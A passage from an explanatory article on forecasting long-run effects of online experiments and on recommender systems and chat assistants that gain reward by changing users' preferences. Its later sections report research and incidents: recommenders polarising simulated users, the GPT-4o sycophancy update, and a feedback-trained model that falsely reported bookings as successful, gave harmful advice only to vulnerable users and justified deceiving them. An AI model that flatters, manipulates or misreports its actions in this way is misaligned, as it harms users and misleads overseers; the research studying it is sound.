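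Wang and colleagues explain why Pinterest did not optimise retention directly. Useful signals are rare, since only about 4% of people who seldom use the site start using it regularly over the following two weeks. When someone comes back, it is hard to tell which earlier recommendation brought them back. Reinforcement learning would also need a lot of data to choose among an enormous number of pins, and a reward designed for the home feed might not suit search or notifications.

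The rewards that Pinterest uses instead arrive the same day, but they can be misleading. In one test, the engineers penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were returning less often. For these users, a look as short as half a second was often a sign of interest. The engineers lowered the threshold to half a second, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both regular and less regular users.

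## How are long-run effects predicted from short experiments?

Most companies keep the short experiment, which treats each user as an independent trial, and add measurements, such as Pinterest's same-day rewards, that should predict how people will react later. They do this instead of waiting a year for a test result or modeling every page that a person sees.

### Proxies at Bing

Bottou and colleagues recommend tracking proxies for user and advertiser satisfaction. Human judges rate how relevant the ads are, which gives a hint of whether users will learn to ignore them. Engineers also use the auctions to estimate advertiser surplus, the value of an advertiser's clicks minus what the advertiser pays for them. An advertiser whose surplus is shrinking has a reason to bid less.

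The researchers also used a proxy as the objective when they tuned Bing's auction. They adjusted the mainline reserves together with a squashing exponent α, which controls how much the estimated click probability counts. Apart from an adjustment for the ad's position, the rank-score becomes

bid × (click probability)^α

Suppose one ad has a $4 bid and a 1% chance of a click, and another has a $1 bid and a 5% chance. With α = 1 their scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so the second ad wins. With α = 0.5 they are 0.40 and 0.22, so the first ad wins. A lower exponent makes sense if the click estimates are unreliable. It also changes the scale of the scores, so the reserves have to change too.

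Bing varied both settings at random for four weeks and recorded 12 million result pages. The researchers reweighted these records to find the settings that maximised advertisement value, meaning what the clicks are worth to advertisers, for each group of similar queries. Raising prices does not increase this value. If the florist in the earlier example is charged 90 cents for a click instead of 60, revenue rises but advertisement value stays at $1. The researchers also capped the average number of mainline ads across all queries to protect users from too many prominent ads.

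Bottou and colleagues call advertisement value a "heuristic proxy" for future revenue. The proxy is sensible, but they do not test how well it predicts future revenue. The cap also limits only the number of ads, so a page can meet it even if its ads are misleading.

### The surrogate index

A proxy can warn that a change may do harm later, but it doesn't say how much. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measurements, called surrogates, into one forecast of the long-run outcome. They use a short experiment together with older records that are long enough to contain both the surrogates and the outcome. The surrogate index is the expected outcome given those measurements:

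index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst uses older records to estimate a function that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run measurements and what was known about each person beforehand. The analyst then applies this function to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction, called the index, between the two groups. If the function is linear, the difference is the sum of the effects on the short-run measurements, each multiplied by its coefficient.

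Suppose a music service tests extra ads for a month and wants to predict their effect on listening in month 12. In its older records, each additional hour of listening in the first month is associated with 0.6 more hours in month 12, and each additional day of use with 0.5 more hours. (These figures are invented.)

| Measurement in month 1 | Effect of the extra ads | Coefficient | Predicted effect on hours in month 12 |
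|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of listening | −0.10 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| Days of use | −0.08 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Index | | | −0.10 |

The forecast is correct under three assumptions. The first is that nothing other than what X records influences both who gets the treatment and how they behave, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once S and X are known, knowing whether a person received the treatment does not help to predict Y. The treatment's whole effect on Y must therefore pass through S, and no hidden cause may affect both S and Y. The third, comparability, is that the relationship between S and Y is the same in the older records as in the new experiment.

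Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in Riverside, California. Researchers had randomly offered it to 4,405 welfare recipients and withheld it from 1,040 others. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Using three other Californian sites as the older records, an index based on the first six quarters predicted 6.1 points. The average effect during those six quarters was 11.7 points, so an analyst who expected it to last would have predicted almost twice the actual nine-year effect.

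The result is encouraging, but an index based on only one quarter would have predicted 1.1 points. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the long-run effect. They propose building a library of indices that have worked for similar programmes, so that others can choose the period in advance.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effects were indistinguishable from the true effects. Targeting rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the study had little power to detect a difference between the index's targeting rule and one based on the true outcome.

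### A change that doesn't end

Job training that helps someone find work early on probably has much of its later effect through that job. Platforms, however, usually test changes they intend to keep, and these continue to affect people after the test ends.

If the music service plays the extra ads for one month only, the forecast of −0.10 hours may be right. If it plays them permanently, two listeners with identical records for the first month will have different futures, because only one of them will hear the extra ads for another eleven months. Suppose these later ads reduce listening by a further 0.20 hours. The true effect is then −0.30 hours, and the index predicts only a third of it. More measurements from the first month would not help, because nobody has heard the later ads yet.

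Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions behind the prediction cannot be tested with these data, because the older records lack the treatment and the experiment lacks the long-run outcome. If surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with a long-run effect of any size. To limit the error, an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as the results of a long test of a similar change.

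A hidden common cause can make the prediction just as wrong, even if the whole effect passes through the measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that it can make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose the music service starts the next album automatically, which adds 0.10 hours of listening in the first month but reduces use by 0.08 days. The index predicts a gain of 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.02 hours. But people with long commutes listen a lot in both month 1 and month 12, so part of the 0.6 coefficient reflects their commutes. If an additional hour causes only 0.2 hours of later listening, the effect is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.04 = −0.02 hours, which is a loss. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another method for such cases.

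Comparability can fail when an experiment tests a new kind of change. Athey and colleagues describe an index, built from records of informative ads, that uses ad clicks to predict purchases. People who clicked on those ads were often interested in the product. A clickbait ad gets clicks without creating interest, so the index would predict purchases that never happen. Adding time spent on the advertiser's site to the index would probably reduce the error.

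### Why the simplest forecast is hard to beat

The easiest way to forecast a long-run effect is to use the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate. Their standard problem is to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect daily users after six months from seven days of data. The autosurrogate is the effect on daily users during those seven days.

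Participants in their workshop agreed that more elaborate forecasts often fail to improve on it. One reason is that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Another is that the outcome often includes the test period, as it did at Netflix. The participants also mostly judged forecasts by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right.

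In the Netflix forecast, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 14 days its own weight. They estimated the weights either from data on the same users before the test or from another test, and both versions were right on average. But large errors were more common than under a normal distribution, so the average error is a poor guide to the worst cases.

An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. When a forecast drops, managers want to know why, and this may be hard to tell from a model with dozens of inputs. Many participants distrusted such models for this reason.

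A conversion factor can correct for an effect that grows slowly. If a week-long test captures 15% of the final effect, as in the earlier example of daily users, the factor is about 6.7. The factor also multiplies the uncertainty, so a margin of error of 0.1 points becomes almost 0.7. The factor cannot turn a gain into a loss, so an autosurrogate would have missed the reversals at Bing, YouTube and Facebook.

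Some outcomes have no useful short-run version. A one-week test cannot measure how many people use a service at least once a month, and few people book a trip in any given week. Participants also doubted that autosurrogates work for revenue when a service can earn more now by annoying its users, or for new products and radical redesigns.

An analyst can also try to extrapolate the trend within a test. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate user learning by subtracting the early gap between the groups from the later one:

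learning = (T₂ − C₂) − (T₁ − C₁)

T and C are the averages for the treatment and control groups in two successive periods. If the treatment group leads by 10 clicks per 100 users in the first week and 9 in the second, the estimated learning effect is −1 click per 100 users. This method works in an ordinary test, whereas designs like Google's require separate groups that start the treatment at different times. It is also better than those designs at detecting learning when nothing else changes. But it counts any other change in the gap, including a seasonal one, as learning.

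Sadeghi and colleagues consider large seasonal errors rare. That is plausible for a strong novelty effect over two weeks, but less so for the small, slow changes that Google studied. Extrapolation also depends on how the effect changes after the test ends, which may not be clear from early data.

### Learning from past experiments

Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that surrogates learned from experiments are better than those learned from ordinary records. Ordinary records can mislead because people with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, and the company doesn't know how much free time they have. At Pandora, estimates from ordinary records sometimes had the wrong sign.

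A biased index can still support good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop had found that effects on their indices correlated strongly with long-run effects. But companies have few long experiments they can use to check this, so they can easily miss a serious problem. Indices also tend to produce narrow margins of error, because a predicted outcome varies less from person to person than a real one. These margins account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

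An analyst can treat each past experiment as one observation and check whether the changes that raised a short-run metric also raised the long-run outcome. This requires at least as many long experiments as metrics in the forecast, so a company with 12 year-long experiments cannot estimate separate weights for 14 metrics without further assumptions. Experiments on one kind of change may also not help predict the effects of another. The participants warned that a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about ranking changes, and that old notification experiments become outdated even for predicting the effects of new notification changes.

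Another problem, correlated measurement error, remains even with many experiments. Random assignment always leaves small differences between groups. If the treatment group happens to include more active people, it will have more clicks this week and more visits next year, even if the treatment does nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, these chance differences make clicks look like a cause of later visits.

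Suppose that clicks have no influence on later visits, and that the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 across experiments. Chance adds a variance of 3, and each additional click that arises by chance comes with 0.8 additional visits, because active people do more of both. The slope that an analyst would find is

(0.8 × chance variance) / (true variance + chance variance)

| Experiments | True variance | Chance variance | Apparent visits per click |
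|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 times as many users in each | 1 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 100 times as many users in each | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Original size, reshuffled groups | 0 | 3 | 0.80 |

The correct answer is zero in every row. Running more experiments of the original size would only make the analyst more confident in the 0.60.

The last row is a test that Sigerson and colleagues recommend for detecting this problem. The analyst randomly reshuffles which users in past experiments count as treated. The new groups differ only by chance, so any relationship between their "effects" on clicks and on visits must be false. If the real experiments show a similar relationship, theirs is poor evidence that clicks matter.

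The most direct remedy is to run larger experiments, but experiments have to share a limited number of users. Using only the experiments with the strongest effects also reduces the error, but these are unusual cases. A third option is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on visits in the other. A chance surplus of active people in one half is unrelated to the makeup of the other half, so it no longer creates a false relationship between the two effects. A simple regression on the split data would still underestimate a real relationship because the measured effects on clicks are noisy, so the analyst also has to correct for that noise.

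### When a team aims at the surrogate

A surrogate can predict a long-run effect well until people try to raise the surrogate itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds in its past experiments that changes which increased engagement on day 7 also increased it on day 60. If a team then raises day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, day-60 engagement may not rise with it.

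As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each 1% increase in engagement on day 7 used to come with a 0.5% increase on day 60. The notifications raise day-7 engagement by 4%, so the surrogate predicts a 2% gain on day 60. But the earlier changes brought people back by making the service more useful, which still mattered on day 60. The notifications work by prompting people to return, and none are sent on day 60. Engagement that day could fall if the notifications annoy people.

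This is the clickbait problem again, but now the company causes it by using the surrogate as a target. A milder version can arise unintentionally when a team chooses among many ideas. If the team launches the ten changes with the highest predicted gains, it will tend to pick changes whose gains the surrogate overestimates.

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) looked for behaviours that predict whether people will visit a platform more often over the next five months. They compared people who had started with the same visiting frequency, which removes some of the difference between heavy and light users. They then used these behaviours as rewards to train a recommender by reinforcement learning, and in live experiments it improved long-term user experience. Live experiments are necessary because logs collected before this training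 cannot show how well the behaviours predict visits once a recommender is trained to produce them.

### Pooling 196 experiments

A company with results from many long experiments can use how their effects developed to predict the long-run effects of new ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Hands Make Light Work* with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Their method, Experiment Reservoir Surrogate, predicts a new experiment's effect at day 55 from its first 20 days.

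The method takes the new experiment's average effect on each day from day 6 to day 19 and selects past results whose effects followed a similar pattern over time, regardless of size, using at most a third of those available. A regression on these past results estimates how the 14 daily effects relate to the effect on day 55, and applying that relationship to the new experiment predicts its day 55 effect. The method needs only daily averages, so it takes seconds or minutes, whereas working with individual users' records can take hours or days.

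Hartog and colleagues assume that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. Some of their theory also assumes that the early effects contain all the information useful for the forecast, so knowing the control group's general level of activity would not improve it. They do not assume that the treatment stops mattering once the analyst knows the short-run results. A permanent change causes no special difficulty if the past experiments also tested permanent changes.

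The DoorDash data are consistent with that second assumption, since adding the control group's results did not significantly improve the predictions (p = 0.36). The data also suggest that an ordinary surrogate index would predict poorly at DoorDash. Such an index relies on treatment effects developing over time in the same way as the outcomes, but the two followed different trends (p = 0.00002).

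The researchers tested the method's accuracy by training it on the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and predicting the next 50. The method had a lower average error than two simplified surrogate methods that also use daily averages, and the researchers call the gain substantial. They report the gain as a percentage improvement, which does not show how large the remaining errors are. They could not compare the method with the usual surrogate index because they had no records of individual users.

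The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. The theory assumes that each experiment is large enough for chance differences between the groups to be negligible. If they are not, a group that happens to have more active customers on day 20 will probably still have more on day 55. A method that predicts this surplus looks accurate, even though the treatment did not cause it. Splitting the users in half would show how much of the accuracy comes from such chance differences. Fifty-five days is also short compared with the year that Pandora's listeners took to react.

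### Comparing the costs

| Approach | Time to a result | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies, such as judged relevance | days or weeks | collecting ratings and deciding how much each proxy counts | the proxy improves while users lose interest for another reason |
| Autosurrogate | an ordinary test | almost none | it misses reversals |
| Surrogate index from ordinary records | an ordinary test | long records of individual users | hidden causes, or a change that keeps acting |
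| Surrogate from past experiments | an ordinary test | many earlier long experiments | chance differences, or a new kind of change |
| Holdout | months or years | some users go without improvements | it measures many changes together |
| Long experiment on one change | months or years | delayed decisions, maintenance and fewer users for other tests | the rest of the product changes in the meantime |

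The four faster approaches also share a sampling problem, because short tests overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens an app every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, but someone who opens it once every 30 days has only about a 23% chance. A forecast that is good for the people in the test may be wrong for those who didn't open the app that week.

Long experiments avoid most of the assumptions behind a forecast, but they often measure the combined effect of a series of updates, when the company may want to know only the effect of the latest version.

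Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments or holdouts. Even a few help, though learning a surrogate from scratch takes many more. Suppose a company launches twenty changes in a year, and its surrogate predicts that they will raise visits by 4% in total. If visits are only 1% higher than in a holdout group without the changes, either the surrogate overestimated the effects or the changes undermined one another. To find out which, the company would have to run long experiments on some of the changes separately.

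## What happens when a system is rewarded for its long-run effect on users?

Surrogates and holdouts help engineers decide which version of a system to launch. A company can also train the system to increase visits or viewing over a long period. This training rewards actions that bring people back, but also actions that make people easier to please.

A contextual bandit algorithm counts only the current page's reward, so it gets no reward for changing what someone will like tomorrow. An algorithm that adds up rewards over a longer horizon also credits a page for changing someone so that they click more later. The total counts clicks gained by changing someone's tastes the same as clicks gained by serving them.

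Researchers call this an incentive to influence users. "Incentive" here means that influencing users would raise the score, not that the system has wishes or plans.

### Losing clicks today to gain more tomorrow

Suppose a news feed shows someone ten articles a day for two days. On each day, all ten are either balanced reports or partisan commentary. The person clicks on 50% of reports and 30% of commentary. A day of commentary changes these tastes, so that the next day the person would click on 80% of commentary and 40% of reports. A day of reports changes nothing. (These figures are invented.)

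| First day | Second day | Clicks on first day | Clicks on second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reports | Commentary | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Commentary | Reports | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Commentary | Commentary | 3 | 8 | 11 |

A bandit algorithm given the click rates shows reports on both days. An algorithm that maximises the two-day total shows commentary on both days, which loses two clicks on the first day and gains three on the second. If it counts a click tomorrow as γ clicks today, choosing commentary raises the total when 3γ > 2, or when γ is above about 0.67. Over 30 days, commentary would bring 235 clicks and reports 150.

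The loss from changing the user happens once, while the gain recurs every day. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a user whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the user is the optimal policy over any sufficiently long horizon.

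The same thing can happen when the reward is accuracy instead of clicks. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. To apply its formulas to an invented case, suppose 70% of viewers like a certain kind of video, and next month's share will be halfway between 70% and whatever the platform predicts now. If only this month's accuracy counts, the best prediction is 70%. If next month's error also counts, at 80% of the weight, the best prediction is 80%. Predicting 80% raises this month's average squared error from 0.21 to 0.22, but it also raises next month's share to 75%. A more one-sided audience is easier to predict, so next month's error is about 0.19 instead of 0.21.

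### Tests with simulated users

These calculations show that a system can have an incentive to influence its users, but training might still fail to find a strategy for doing so. The main tests of this use simulated users, whose reactions the researchers programmed. They can therefore show what an algorithm learns when influencing users increases its reward, but not how often influencing real people would increase it.

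Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested algorithms that were supposed to ignore the future. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

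Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An algorithm that maximises only the current reward should therefore defect, and with a basic learning method it almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an algorithm side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the copies often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its current reward. Copies that had cooperated earlier tended to score better when the method compared them, so the method kept more of them.

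Companies also select among versions when they run tests for several weeks and keep whichever version people use most. This selection is much weaker because it compares few versions, but it can still favour a version that changes its users. A system may therefore be subject to a long-run incentive even if its algorithm treats every decision separately.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users always become more interested in the topics they are shown, and visit more often when they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders could not benefit from influencing users.

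*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. The simulated users started with similar tastes, but users with certain other tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to serve. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

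| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its choices were worth about nothing when judged by people's initial tastes. It had moved most people's tastes towards the same point.

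The researchers trained the recommender in the last row to do well on all three scores. They call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it is larger than the whole gain from the longer horizon. A company that wanted a long horizon to raise engagement would have little reason to accept this loss voluntarily.

A real platform can't observe its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated clicks. The model correctly ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without it. But when the researchers also used the model to train the recommenders, it gave the one without the penalty a combined score more than twice the true value. A platform that relied on such a model could identify the better recommender and still underestimate the harm done by the other.

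In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call a strategy that exploits changes in users' opinions "user tampering". They define it by comparing the policy an algorithm learns with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two differ, the algorithm is exploiting its influence on users.

The simulation had five types of user, each of whom saw 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. An article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. This simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

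Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

A simple calculation explains the order. The most left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lost an expected 0.3 clicks. If that raised the user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing article to 44% (an invented figure), the system would need to show at least eight more left-wing articles to gain more clicks than it lost. The strategy would therefore increase total clicks early in the session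 but not near the end.

The strategy brought little benefit even in a simulation that allowed it, because a simple rule earned a similar reward by choosing sources at random for ten articles and then keeping to the most successful one. So an engineer who compared only engagement would see little difference between a policy that polarises people and one that mostly doesn't.

### Short-sighted systems change people too

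A short horizon removes the algorithm's incentive to change users, but the algorithm can still change them. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, explain how this can happen. In the self-reinforcing case they study, a click on an item increases the person's interest in it, and ignoring the item reduces that interest. If μ is the interest, the chance of a click is

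1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

At μ = 0 this probability is 50%, so interest is as likely to rise as to fall. If it rises, clicks become more likely than not, and interest tends to keep rising. The researchers prove that under mild conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started, which they call degeneracy.

In the simulations, two common bandit algorithms soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Random recommendations also caused degeneracy, but slowly. Degeneracy was fastest when the system always showed the items whose appeal grew most with exposure, a strategy that also maximised clicks in the long run. Optimising for long-run clicks could therefore make the problem worse, but the problem also occurred without it.

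To slow the process, Jiang and colleagues suggest more random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system doesn't have to repeat any item endlessly. Their results depend on the assumption that showing people something they're interested in makes them more interested. If repetition bored them instead, their interest would come back down.

A short horizon can even favour harmful influence such as clickbait, because it leaves out the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon discourages clickbait, but it also increases the reward for slowly changing people's preferences, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive for harmful influence.

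### Giving no credit for changing the user

Another approach keeps the long horizon but leaves out part of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no credit for reward that it obtains by changing its users. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the environment, because it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by manipulating them. The score for an action a is

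U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is how the user's preferences would have developed under a default action ā.

In the news example, suppose the default is balanced reports, which leave the person's tastes unchanged. Commentary on both days would then score 3 + 3 = 6, because the system has to count the second day's clicks at the original rate of 30%. Reports would score 10, so the system would choose them. Commentary would actually bring 11 clicks, but its score would leave out the five that come from the changed tastes.

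This differs from rewarding a system for keeping people the same. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets a reward of 10, while an agent with the new objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person has already fallen in, the second agent takes the short path too. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a user's new interest without being rewarded for creating it.

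The method requires an estimate of how preferences would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding preferences fixed. Holding them fixed is easiest, but the estimate soon becomes outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed but keeps getting few political articles because the system relies on an old user model.

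Randomised experiments alone can't provide the estimate either when effects extend over several steps. In the news example, the analyst would need to know how someone would respond to a second day of commentary if they still had the tastes of someone who had seen only reports. No such person exists, so the analyst has to rely on a model of the user and its assumptions.

Even with a good estimate, the system can change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues designed. The method slowed the change in people's interests, but did not stop it, and had little effect on accuracy. Some change was inevitable because people in that simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests.

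The method is therefore safe only if changes that nobody aims for are usually harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. They also say the condition would fail if the content that interests someone most also radicalises them.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each copy of an algorithm to a different group of users at every step, so the benefit of changing users goes to the next copy. Context swapping worked well in simple tests such as the prisoner's dilemma. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the news recommender, it slowed the change in users at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

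### Which version of a person's preferences should count?

All these remedies need a standard for judging what a system does to someone whose preferences change. In the news example, which policy is better depends on the standard.

| Tastes used to score both days | Reports on both days | Commentary on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes | 10 | 6 |
| Tastes on each day | 10 | 11 |
| Final tastes | 10 | 16 |

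Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards in the 2024 paper and find problems with all of them. Scoring a system by users' final tastes gives it the strongest incentive to change them, because users who have been thoroughly changed will also approve of the change. The researchers liken this to the usual way of training chat assistants on human ratings, in which people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

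Scoring a system by users' initial tastes avoids this problem but can hold people to preferences they no longer have. If someone prefers commentary when the system first measures their tastes, the system will keep showing it after they lose interest, and may even act to revive the old preference. This scoring can also favor a change that the person will regret. Carroll and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone longs to become a poet but would hate the life. An assistant scored by that initial ambition would keep the person writing poetry even though it made them miserable.

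Another standard uses the preferences people would have developed without the system. This allows for natural change but gives up the benefits of systems that are meant to change people, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. The most cautious of the eight standards allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. When the versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

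More data would not settle which standard to use. If the ten articles of commentary were ten lessons in a difficult language, with the same click rates, many people would welcome the change they now find objectionable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A company should state its standard openly, because it already chooses one implicitly when it bases the reward on engagement.

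### The GPT-4o update

Chat assistants can influence people more directly than a feed, because they give advice and respond to what each person tells them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

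OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the update's release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

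This looks more like clickbait than like a long-horizon strategy. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer now, not whether the advice turns out well. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement, copied on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

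OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help, since someone who follows flattering but bad advice may be unhappy with it a month later. But it would also reward an assistant for making people more dependent on it or easier to satisfy. Whether the remedy works depends on what OpenAI counts as satisfaction and whether it can detect these changes in users.

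The evidence from this episode is limited. OpenAI observed that the model's answers had changed, but its explanation of the cause is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect on users. The update was available for only a few days, too short to show whether months of flattery would change what people want from an assistant.

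### Training on simulated feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training on user ratings under controlled conditions. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

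The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, its ticket-booking tool failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use. Some rewarded answers that encouraged the behaviour, and the model learned to give such answers.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and earlier messages, and gave them such advice while still answering everyone else appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An A/B test could also miss this behaviour, because the average harm across all users would be only a fiftieth of the harm to those affected.

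The researchers tried two main safeguards. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether the weather was good enough.

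In one setting, which resembles the two-day news example, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn this strategy when the later reward exists, but not that real conversations provide that reward.

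Most of the harm arose without a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. Training was unstable in those runs, so the result may reflect a weak training method and does not show that longer horizons are safe.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often supported deceiving people for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so it may not be evidence of a motive. They measured a change in the model's answers after training, which the ratings are enough to explain.

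A company could test whether an assistant also changes real people by ending a long experiment with a post-period, as Google did to measure ads blindness, and comparing what the two groups ask for and which answers they prefer. It would have to switch off the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and exclude both groups' data from personalised training, so that the assistant's own learning did not affect the comparison. It would also have to choose versions it had good reason to think were safe, so the experiment could not test the kinds of manipulation that cause the most concern.
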